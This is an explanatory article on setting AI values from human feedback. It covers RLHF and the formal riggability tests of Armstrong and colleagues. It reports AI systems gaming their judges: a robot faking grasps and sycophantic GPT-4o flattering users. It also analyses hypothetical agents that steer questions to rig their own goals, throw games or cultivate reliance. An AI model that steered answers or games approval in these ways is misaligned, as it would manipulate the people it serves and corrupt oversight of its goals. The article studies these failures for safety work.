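# Setting an AI's values from human feedback, and whether bans on coercive or manipulative questioning can be enforced

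## Why an AI would take its values from human answers, and what can go wrong

Setting an AI's values from human feedback means using people's ratings, comparisons, answers and corrections to decide what the AI aims at. The main alternative is to write the aims down in advance. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now rely partly on human feedback to set their models' aims. The approach depends on value elicitation, which means asking people questions to find out what they value. Their answers depend partly on the way of asking, which includes wording, order, context, tone, who asks, and anything else about a question that can change the answer while the options stay the same. An AI that chooses the questions can therefore influence the values it ends up with.

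An obvious remedy is to ban certain ways of asking, usually coercion and manipulation. Coercion gets an answer through threats or pressure that leave the person no acceptable alternative. Manipulation, though definitions differ, influences the person by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. Whether anyone could enforce such a ban on a capable AI depends on how the AI learns from answers, how much questions can influence people, and what the AI is trying to do.

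### Why designers stopped writing the goal by hand

The technical background is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each course of events. Writing a good one is hard. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares it to designing the scoring for a game. The designer usually starts with a proxy, a simple rule that seems to fit what the user wants. The agent then finds an easy behaviour that scores highly on the proxy but is nothing like what the user had in mind, so the designer adds a requirement and tries again.

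For some tasks, it is unclear how to specify a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and there is no evident way to express a well-scrambled egg in those terms. A person could demonstrate the task and let the system infer the goal, but this fails when people cannot perform the behaviour themselves, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can still recognise the right behaviour when they see it, which is all that learning from feedback requires.

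According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated agent learned to do a backflip from about 900 individual human judgments, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, a formula that rewarded backward rotation and increased the reward with height and a few other quantities. The agent trained with that formula also flipped, but much less elegantly.

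### How learning from comparisons works

The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes at the same time. An agent acts in a simulated world and tries to collect as much reward as it can, according to the system's current estimate of the reward function. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The system discards the pairs that cannot be compared. It adjusts its estimate of the reward function to fit all the judgments so far, and the agent continues with the new estimate.

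The link between judgments and rewards is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total estimated reward over the first and the second clip. The model gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. If the first clip leads by one point, it is about 73%, and if it leads by three, about 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward function means choosing the estimate that makes people's actual judgments most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, so their model never gives either clip more than a 95% chance of being preferred.

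The method takes little human time. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, at three to five seconds a pair. Each task took them between half an hour and five hours, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its world.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described a system that already chose which questions to ask people. It trained several reward estimates in parallel and sent people the pairs of clips on which those estimates disagreed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse on some tasks. It was harmless as far as manipulation is concerned, because it selected pairs for uncertainty, regardless of which clip the person would choose. People wrote the instructions, and the form of the question never changed.

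The same outline carried over to language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF once dominated chatbot tuning, but it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Developers use RLHF where no answer key exists and they have little to go on except what people say they prefer.

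Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the collection of feedback as

$$y = f(\mathcal{H}, x, \epsilon)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $\mathcal{H}$ the person, $x$ the example on show and $\epsilon$ random noise. The formula also rests on the assumption that the person's desires are consistent with some reward function. Casper and colleagues say that the framework departs from reality in several ways. An important one here is that the formula has no term for how the question is asked. If two wordings of a question produce different answers, a system built on this model has to attribute the difference to noise or to the person's values. The survey touches on this problem when it discusses annotators' instructions. It describes the choice of instructions as a second layer of arbitrary choice, on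 top of the choice of annotators, and reports no public research up to 2023 on how the framing of those instructions affects the answers.

### When the answer becomes a target

A reward model approximates what people want, and an agent that optimises hard against it tends to find where the approximation is wrong. Lambert treats this over-optimisation as a persistent risk of the method. With human feedback, some of the errors come from the people judging. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from approval and has no separate record of what is good, so training favours whatever wins approval, whether or not it is deserved. They class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that fully solving it would require a different method.

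In one of the 2017 experiments, people watched a simulated robot on a screen and judged its attempts to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth. The fix worked because the hand either held the object or didn't, and somebody noticed that it didn't.

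Eight years later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in the widely used ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Small trials before the release had looked good because the users in them liked the model. A few expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reaction. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own and names several causes, so the episode is weak evidence about the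 thumbs signal by itself. But it shows that a model can drift towards pleasing its judges without anyone intending it, and that more feedback from the same judges may not reveal the drift.

In both cases the question was fixed. The robot did not choose what the judges compared, and ChatGPT did not design the thumbs buttons. The situation changes when the AI also asks the questions, and changes again if it keeps acting while its goal is still undecided. Armstrong and colleagues note that learning a reward function and optimising for it are typically separate stages. If an agent does both at once, the human's feedback becomes something for it to optimise. Suppose a person's answer will settle which of two goals the agent pursues, and one goal is much easier to score well on. An agent that simply maximises its expected score does better if the answer favours the easy goal, so it has a reason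 to use any wording of the question that makes that answer more likely. The agent need not be hostile towards the person or lie to do this.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a small example in which an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and is rewarded, indirectly, when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm therefore has an incentive to give the user the password while nominally asking for it. The exchange would still look like a question and an answer, but the algorithm would get no information from the user.

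Keeping the stages apart would remove this incentive, but it would also lose the benefits of collecting feedback while the agent is still learning. Christiano and colleagues found that such feedback improved the agent's performance and stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward estimate. Judgments collected before the agent starts to act cannot cover behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Designers therefore have a good reason to keep asking while the agent is acting, which is also when the agent could gain from the answers. A formal test can settle whether a given design lets the agent shift its own goal.

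### AI systems that already ask

Some AI systems already conduct interviews about what people want. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a research tool called Anthropic Interviewer. Researchers set the goals of a study, Claude drafts an interview guide with a list of questions, and the researchers revise and approve it. Claude then holds the conversations, adapts its follow-up questions to each person's replies, and helps to analyse the results. The company says the findings help shape how it builds Claude. They affect Claude much less directly than comparisons affect a reward model, since people are involved at several steps. Nothing suggests that Claude steers these interviews towards answers that suit it.

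The interviews show how much a follow-up question can change an answer. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries over one week in December 2025. Many began with productivity, such as a wish to automate their e-mail. When Claude asked what they hoped this would make possible, they brought up other priorities, such as spending more time with family. Anthropic treats the later answer as the underlying wish. That may well be right, and a good human interviewer would have asked the same question. But a question about deeper hopes also invites a certain kind of reply, and the change in answers isn't enough to show whether the question uncovered a wish or suggested one. Claude also sorted the conversations into categories afterwards, so the same model influenced both the questions and the interpretation of the answers.

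Answers from the public can also feed into written rules. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted changes where they disagreed. The result still depends on which questions OpenAI asked and how it worded them, even though no reward function was involved.

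### Questions that existing values do not settle

The judges of the grasping robot had missed a fact. Stuart Armstrong, lead author of the 2020 paper on learning reward functions, describes a harder kind of case, which he calls morally underdefined. In such a case, a person's existing values give no settled answer, so different ways of asking can produce different answers.

One of his examples concerns whole brain emulations, hypothetical computer copies of human minds. Suppose people could be copied this way, but only imperfectly. Emulation would end death and perhaps most suffering, but each person might lose every memory more than a year old and keep only an archive of images and videos to consult. Or their personality might change, subtly or a great deal. Nobody has had to decide whether to accept such an offer before, and ordinary convictions about death, memory and identity conflict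 here. An AI could describe the offer as a cure for death with a side effect on memory, or as the replacement of a person by someone who has only read that person's diary. Neither description is false, and the same people might well accept the offer under one and refuse it under the other.

Any ban on manipulation is hard to apply in such cases. If a person had a settled view beforehand, a judge could in principle compare the answer with that view and find that the question had distorted the answer. In an underdefined case there is no earlier view, and the AI cannot avoid affecting the outcome because it has to word the question somehow. Armstrong worries about choices that trade a huge possible good against a huge possible harm, where people might find the decisive objection only after the decision.

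### Shah's procedure

The best-known short answer to this problem comes from a 2021 online discussion between Armstrong and Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher. Armstrong had argued that a powerful AI cannot be safe in some general sense first and learn human values later. Any powerful AI affects the world, he wrote, and only human values determine which effects count as large or dangerous. A slight change to the planets' orbits would move far more mass than all human beings contain, but people care far more about the human beings. Shah agreed that a safe AI would contain some information about human values, but he saw no need to build in all of them, because the AI could do what a well-motivated human would do on someone else's behalf.

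Elsewhere in the discussion Armstrong put a scenario to Steven Byrnes, another researcher, and Shah took it up too. An AI knows that its actions will lead to the deployment of one new AI design instead of another, and both designs would push the world into uncharted territory. What should it do? Shah answered that it should do what a well-motivated personal assistant would do, and spelled this out in a few lines:

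1. The AI tells the person about the options, gives true and useful information about the consequences of each, and asks which to choose.
2. If the AI can perfectly predict the person's responses in all possible situations, and the final answer depends on something like the order of the questions, it goes up a level. It asks how the person would like it to draw out their views or help them reflect. This is a meta-level question, a question about how to ask.
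3. If going up levels does not solve the problem either, the AI picks at random among the options or takes an average.
4. If time is short and the AI cannot get the person's opinion, it makes its best guess at what the person would prefer and acts on it.

Shah assumed that the emergency case would be rare. The proposal is a comment in a discussion thread, and it leaves gaps. The AI asks a meta-level question when it can predict a person's answers perfectly, but the proposal doesn't say what it should do when it can predict them fairly well but not perfectly. Shah also did not say what the AI should average, and it is hard to see what the average of two AI designs would be. Meta-level questions and averaging should be judged separately. Still, the procedure is definite enough to test, and it is attractive because it expects the AI to notice that a person's answers depend on the questions it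 asks, and to raise this with the person.

Armstrong replied in December 2021 with *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, a post inspired by his discussions with Rebecca Gorman. He compared the idea to a scaled-up form of informed consent and objected that it would not contain a malevolent superintelligent AI, or one whose only motive was to satisfy the feedback rule. He thought it would work only for a well-motivated AI, one trying to find out what people want, and that getting such an AI might already require much of the knowledge of human values the questions were meant to supply.

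Shah's wording had assumed a well-motivated assistant from the start, so the two sides were closer than the objection suggests. They disagreed about how much an AI must know about human values before it can ask well, which affects how detailed the rules for asking must be. Neither side resolved the practical problem that designers may be unable to tell whether their AI is well-motivated. A rule about questioning is most useful to designers in that situation, provided it still works when the AI's motive is bad.

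People also disagreed about the size of the danger. When another participant pressed Shah about AI-driven persuasion, he guessed that failure to give AI systems the right motives was about a hundred times more likely than persuasion to be an existential problem. The other participant thought it was between one and five times as likely. Shah called his own figures "very fake numbers", and they are best taken as evidence of how widely informed people disagreed.

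Anyone designing or judging such a procedure does best to start with the learning process, the rule that turns what the AI has done and observed, including people's answers, into probabilities over reward functions, and check whether the AI's own actions can shift the expected result. If they can, the size of the problem depends on how much the way of asking influences real people, which only experiments can measure. The designer can then specify which ways of asking are allowed, and enforce those limits by removing the AI's incentive to steer the answers or by detecting and penalising forbidden questions. The designer can also put the same question to people in many ways to see whether their answers agree, and ask them how they want to be asked. How much of a ban on coercive or manipulative questioning can be enforced depends on the results of these steps.

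## Test whether the AI can steer the answers that set its goal

Suppose a household robot has a switch with two settings, tidy and cook, and its owner is meant to choose between them. Cooking gives the robot more reward on average, so it has a reason to flip the switch itself or to influence the owner until she flips it. The example comes from *Rigged reward learning*, an early blog post on the problem, and "rigging" covers both moves. Armstrong and colleagues later gave a mathematical test for rigging. A designer can apply the test to any procedure if she can write down how questions and answers lead to a goal, without first deciding which questions are fair.

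### What the test examines

The agent acts and observes in turn for a fixed number of rounds, $n$. When it is eliciting values, an action may be a question and an observation the reply. The full record is a complete history:

$$h_n = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$$

A learning process, $\rho$, takes a complete history and gives a probability to each reward function $R$:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

This definition is very broad. "Adopt whatever goal the person names" is a learning process, and so is "adopt whatever goal you find written on the ground", even if the agent wrote it there. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper, defends this breadth. It argues that a procedure called "learning" may not be learning, so the definition has to include bad procedures before further conditions can rule them out.

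Stating those conditions requires three more terms. An environment, $\mu$, is a full account of how the world, including the people in it, would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, $\xi$, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's plan for choosing actions.

### The two conditions

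A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change. In symbols, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment, such that for every complete history

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The agent uses its history to infer which environment it is probably in, and that environment determines its goal. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about the goal, but not the goal itself.

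A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift its expected result. The expected result is an average of reward functions, weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

An equal mixture of two reward functions, for example, gives every course of events the mean of its two scores. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

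$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable.

The second condition is a version of a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday should already be more confident today. Likewise, an agent with an unriggable process cannot plan a series of questions that will, on average, move it towards the goal it finds easier. Every uninfluenceable process meets this condition because the environment fixes the goal. The agent's expectations about its goal are then expectations about the environment, and no plan for gathering evidence can predictably shift them.

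Neither condition guarantees that the agent learns the right thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to find out from them whether humans prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer as its goal, it passes the test, because it has learned a real fact about what that guard says. But that fact may be a poor guide to what humans want. A more careful AI, which first works out which guard is honest and consults him once it is sure, fails the test. If it expects the honest guard to say "cake" and finds death easier to deliver, it can put off becoming sure, or force the guard to say "death".

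### One rule, three sets of beliefs

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Whichever parent the child asks, the banker reward function, $R_B$, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, $R_D$, gives 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. There are four possible environments. In BB both parents would say banker, and in DD both would say doctor. In BD the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and in DB it is the other way round.

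The child follows the same rule throughout. Only its prior over the four environments changes.

| What the child believes | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB and DD have probability ½ each | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$ | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments have probability ¼ | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$ | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
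| BD is certain | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the matter is closed before the child opens its mouth, and either parent will reveal the result.

If all four environments are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying banker, so on average it makes no difference whom the child asks. But no fact about the world fixes the goal. Suppose a rule $\eta$ did fix the goal in each environment. When the mother says banker, the child adopts banking with certainty, although BB and BD are both still possible, so $\eta$ must assign banking to BD. When the father says doctor, the child adopts medicine with certainty, although BD and DD are both still possible, so $\eta$ must also assign medicine to BD. This is a contradiction, because $\eta$ assigns only one goal to each environment.

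If BD is certain, the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues say this is not really learning.

A little algebra covers the cases in between. The chance of hearing "banker" is $P(BB) + P(BD)$ from the mother and $P(BB) + P(DB)$ from the father. Asking the mother instead of the father therefore changes the chance by

$$P(BD) - P(DB)$$

A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. In case BD, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. In case DB, their answers are reversed. The process is uninfluenceable if both cases have zero probability, unriggable if their probabilities are equal, and riggable otherwise. The banker's goal is worth nine points more than the doctor's, so by asking the mother instead of the father, the child gains on average nine times the probability of BD minus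 that of DB. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the gain is 0.9 points. To tell whether the process is riggable, a designer needs to know both the rule "do what the parent says" and what the agent believes about the people it will ask.

Choosing how to word a question can have the same effect as choosing which parent to ask. Rohin Shah, reviewing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in May 2020, gave the example of a student, Sandra, who has to find out from her teacher when a project is due. Sandra expects that a plain question would get the answer "later this week", so she asks whether it is due next week or the week after. The teacher may well say "next week". If so, Sandra gets a later deadline without lying or making a threat.

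### When the average stays put and the agent still gains

An unriggable process can still leave the agent a great deal of control. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white with the goal that white wins, and on tails it plays black with the goal that black wins. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. It then plays every game to lose, the reverse of what the designer intended.

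Shah made a similar point about Sandra. Suppose she can get early deadlines for the easy projects and late ones for the hard projects, while the overall mix of early and late deadlines stays the same. The expected deadline does not change, but her projects as a whole become easier to finish on time. Shah thought this would probably pass the stricter test of uninfluenceability too, depending on how one formalised it.

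An agent can also change the spread of its possible goals without changing their average. If it starts out evenly divided between two goals, it can ask and become certain of one, or not ask and stay divided, and the expected result is the same. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, another early post, describes how an agent may randomise its preferences as an artificial substitute for learning when the real learning process is slow or incomplete. Tossing a coin instead of asking the person would satisfy the unriggable condition, but the person would have no say in the goal.

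The researcher Ryan Carey suggested a way to put the distinction in the language of medical trials, in a comment under Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). Being uninfluenceable, he guessed, is like a zero individual treatment effect: the agent's choice makes no difference in any single case. Being unriggable is like a zero average treatment effect, where differences may exist but cancel out. (Carey wrote "riggability", but the sense requires its opposite.)

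Assigning wordings at random can miss an AI's ability to steer answers. Suppose 50 people out of 100 would say yes only to wording A, and the other 50 only to wording B. A researcher who assigns the wordings at random will find about 50% yes under each and conclude that wording has no effect. But an AI that can tell the two groups apart can get 100 yeses, or none. The formal definition rules this out because it requires the expected result to stay fixed from every partial history, which includes everything the AI has already observed about the person. An experiment can rule it out only if the researcher compares wordings among people about whom the AI has the same information.

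Even then, the experiment can show that a process is riggable but not that it is uninfluenceable. Once a person has heard a question in one wording, a researcher can rarely find out how they would have answered if they had heard the other wording first.

### Almost the same condition

Armstrong and colleagues proved (Theorem 4) that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a different set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every complete history. Observations are also equally probable under both. An agent would therefore behave the same way under either process.

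A matching process exists mostly because there are more environments than histories. Building it requires choosing a reward function for each environment so that the averages come out right for each history. If the agent has two possible actions and two possible observations in each of two rounds, there are 64 deterministic environments and 16 complete histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to fit the averages. A fit could be impossible only if two policies had different expected results, and in an unriggable process every policy has the same expected result.

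*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 post, illustrates this with a ghost that has firm views on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. From the child's point of view, each parent still has an even chance of saying banker. But the ghost's opinion alone now determines the goal, whichever parent the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable.

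The two stories differ once the child learns something extra. If it finds the ghost's diary, its expectations change equally for both parents. If there is no ghost and it finds the mother's diary, it might learn that she is certain to answer "banker". The father still has an even chance of saying banker, so the child expects 10 points from asking her and 5.5 from asking him. A process that is unriggable only because two probabilities happen to be equal will usually become riggable once the agent gets better information. This matters for any AI that questions people, since it may have read their messages or talked to them for months.

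Theorem 4 is less reassuring than it seems, because the matching environments can be absurd. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that they may have to include "impossible" ones. In the chess game, suppose a hidden fact settles the agent's goal, and the coin always lands to fit that goal, whether or not the agent makes the swap. Every probability is unchanged and the process now counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent still makes the swap and throws the game. A designer should therefore ask for a process that is uninfluenceable in environments she believes in, which rules out those where coins land to suit a hidden plan or all people speak for one ghost.

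### Losing under every goal

Riggable processes have a worse defect, which is that they can lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower under every reward function it might end up with. In the earlier example, the child is certain that its mother will say banker and its father doctor. Suppose asking the mother now loses the child one point under both reward functions. Asking the father is then better under either one, since it gives 10 points instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. The child still asks the mother, because her answer makes it a banker with 9 points, while the father's would make it a doctor with 1.

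The explanation lies in what the agent maximises. The value of a policy is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The history $h_n$ appears twice in the inner sum because it determines which reward function applies and is also scored by that function. The agent can therefore accept a worse course of events in return for a reward function that scores it more highly. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Sandra does it when she spends today trying to sway her teacher, although starting the project today would have been best whatever the deadline.

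A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a post that uses "unbiased" as an older word for unriggable, describes an agent that can ask a person whether they want heroin or administer it without asking. If it administers the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and adopts a goal that gives 5 for administering and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent adopts a goal that gives −1 for administering and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both goals, but the agent scores each action by the goal that action leads to, so it administers the heroin for 5 rather than asking for 1.

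Every riggable process is close to this kind of behaviour. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if someone could replace its reward functions, in a way that preserves averages and the structure of the process, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

The proof constructs the exchange from two actions, $a$ and $a'$, that lead to different expected goals, $R_1$ and $R_2$. A riggable process always has such a pair at some point. The proof then uses new scores that make $a$ one point worse than $a'$ under either goal. Under $R_1$, $a$ scores 1 and $a'$ scores 2. Under $R_2$, $a$ scores −1 and $a'$ scores 0. An agent that takes $a$ ends up with $R_1$ and gets 1, while an agent that takes $a'$ ends up with $R_2$ and gets 0. So the agent takes $a$, even though $a$ scores one point less under either goal. The construction doesn't work for an unriggable process, because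 there the two expected goals are always the same.

In the other direction, if the process is unriggable, an agent that maximises its expected score never picks a policy that another policy beats with certainty under every reward function. For each reward function, we can set a bar between the better policy's worst result and the worse policy's best result. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and so to the same average bar. The better policy's expected score is above that average bar, and the worse policy's is below it.

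Theorem 7 does not imply that every riggable system sacrifices value under its actual reward functions. The scores in the proof are chosen to produce a sacrifice, and the child who has access to both parents without penalty gives up nothing. But in that example a one-point penalty was enough to cause a sacrifice, and real questioning always takes some time and attention.

### What the formalism leaves out

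Shah thought the paper blamed the wrong thing. In his account, the trouble starts when designers train the part of a system that acts but don't change its update rule, the part that interprets evidence about people's preferences. The acting part then learns to trick the update rule, which can happen even if the person's values are perfectly clear. In his example, Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot's update rule is to infer that she likes whichever fruit she eats. The robot finds a rigid apple easier to grasp, so it throws the bananas away, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it even if she had preferred bananas.

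Shah's remedy was to train both parts together, as in assistance games, where the agent tries to maximise a reward that the person knows and it does not. He added that a badly specified prior or update rule could still do harm. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that a system that updates a prior on evidence can look like honest learning and still be open to manipulation. For example, a process that starts from a 50–50 prior and updates on what a person says is riggable if the AI can influence what the person says. The disagreement is mainly about whether to test for rigging separately or to choose a design in which it should not arise.

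The test can also miss coercive or manipulative questioning because, by definition, a process that always returns the same reward function is uninfluenceable, whatever that function rewards. If the function counts how many times people say yes, the agent can't steer its goal but still has a strong reason to press people for a yes. Passing the test therefore rules out the motive to obtain an easier goal, but other motives for such questioning may remain.

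The designer has to examine the learning process itself to tell whether it is riggable, because observing the agent is not enough. Any learning process, riggable or not, gives an agent the same incentives as some single complicated reward function, and Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot work out from that function whether the process was riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers of an uninfluenceable one must work out a lot rigorously in advance. Even "asking a parent" would need definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a machine could apply. Having to specify so much in advance conflicts with the reason for collecting feedback during training, which was to correct mistakes nobody had foreseen. They leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process, as a compromise,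 could be easier to specify and change.

### Checking a real procedure

For a real procedure, the definitions come down to finding every choice the AI makes and asking whether the expected goal depends on it.

1. Who picks the question, including its wording, its order and any follow-ups?
2. Who picks the respondent?
3. Who decides when to ask, and when to stop?
4. Who turns the replies into a goal?
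5. For each choice that the AI makes, would the expected result change if it chose differently, given what it knows about the person?

The third question is included because of the guards. An AI that adopts a goal only after asking can avoid an unwelcome goal by never asking. An agent did this in a small simulation by Armstrong and colleagues.

OpenAI wrote the questions and recruited the respondents for its public survey on its Model Spec, so the AI has little opportunity to influence the first two items. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude chose the follow-up questions and sorted the answers, so the first and fourth items need checking, although the answers could affect the model only through people. In Shah's procedure, the AI controls nearly everything. It words the questions, decides whether the answers depend on the order of the questions, and judges whether time is too short to ask.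 It also carries out the fifth check itself, which is reasonable if it is trying to find out what people want but of very little use otherwise.

The designer also has to run the test over a realistic length of time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice can grow with use, and the AI's messages affect how fast. If the AI's reward is the person's approval in each round, then above a certain level of patience its best strategy switches from simply answering to cultivating reliance. In one worked example, the AI never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. This result comes from a mathematical model and concerns reliance on advice, not answers about values. It still gives designers a clear reason to repeat the test whenever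 sessions or the AI's memory get longer, because a limit on influence certified only at deployment can miss an incentive that appears later.

Most real procedures will fail a demand for exactly zero influence, so some researchers propose a budget. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sets one limit, $\delta_{\max}$, on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step, and another, $B$, on the total shift. A designer who represents preferences as probabilities over a person's choices can express the shift using a standard measure of distance between distributions. This budget covers changes in the person, whereas riggability concerns changes in the AI's goal, but a designer could limit the gap between the expected results of two wordings in the same way. She would have to choose a baseline for comparison. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that this may be minimal intervention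 in some settings, and a human tutor in education. She would also have to know how large the shifts are. The parent example supplied the two probabilities needed to calculate the difference, but for real people and wordings somebody has to measure it.

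## Measure how far the way of asking moves people's answers

The two probabilities in the parent example correspond, for a real question, to the shares of people who give a certain answer under two ways of asking. Psychologists have measured such differences for decades, and recent experiments have used an AI as an adviser or persuader. Hardly any of these experiments let an AI word a question about somebody's values, so a designer has to estimate the effect from related cases.

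### How to run the measurement

The basic design is a randomised trial. A researcher asks each participant for their attitude on some issue, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. She then assigns participants by lot to a neutral condition or to a steering condition, where something about the exchange favours one answer. Afterwards she asks for the attitude again and gives people a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. If $A$ is the average attitude in a group, the effect of steering is

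$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})_{\text{steered}} - (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})_{\text{neutral}}$$

Suppose the steered group moves from 40 to 55 and the neutral group from 40 to 42. The effect is 15 minus 2, or 13 points. Subtracting the neutral group's change removes the small drift that occurs whenever someone asks twice. The chance to act matters because people give up nothing by moving a slider, and some move it to please the researcher.

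This design is harder to use with morally underdefined questions because there may be no neutral condition. In Armstrong's example of imperfect brain emulation, "a cure for death" and "replacement by someone who has read your diary" each favor an answer, and it isn't obvious what a neutral description would be. A researcher can still compare two conditions that push in opposite directions. The gap between the answers measures how much control the asker has, without anyone having to decide which wording is fair. The baseline question can also affect answers, because people who have just committed to a number may defend it. A careful researcher would leave that question out for a random part of the sample and see whether the results change.

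An answer someone gives five minutes after being steered may not last until the next day. Researchers can distinguish a passing answer from a lasting change of view only by following up weeks or months later, which most of the studies below did not do.

### Order and position

Very small changes in how a question is presented can change people's answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. Wu also cites a recent experiment in which simple changes of wording or display shifted the preferences of people who give feedback to AI systems.

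The order in which people read moral cases can change how they judge them. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities by varying which case in a pair came first. In one pair, based on the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley. In one case, the bystander would do this by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing someone into its path. People usually judge the pushing worse, but those who read about it first were more inclined to rate the two cases alike.

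The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as among everyone else. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. This is worrying for value elicitation because an AI that learned a principle from someone would apply it to many cases. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a forced delay and encouraged people to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not shrink the effects, and they were no smaller among philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

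These experiments recorded people's momentary answers to invented cases. They compared groups, so they cannot show which people would have answered differently in the other order, and many presumably would have answered the same. Still, answers to moral questions may often depend on order in the way that sends Shah's procedure up a level, and choosing experts as respondents would not avoid this.

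### People who defend an answer they did not give

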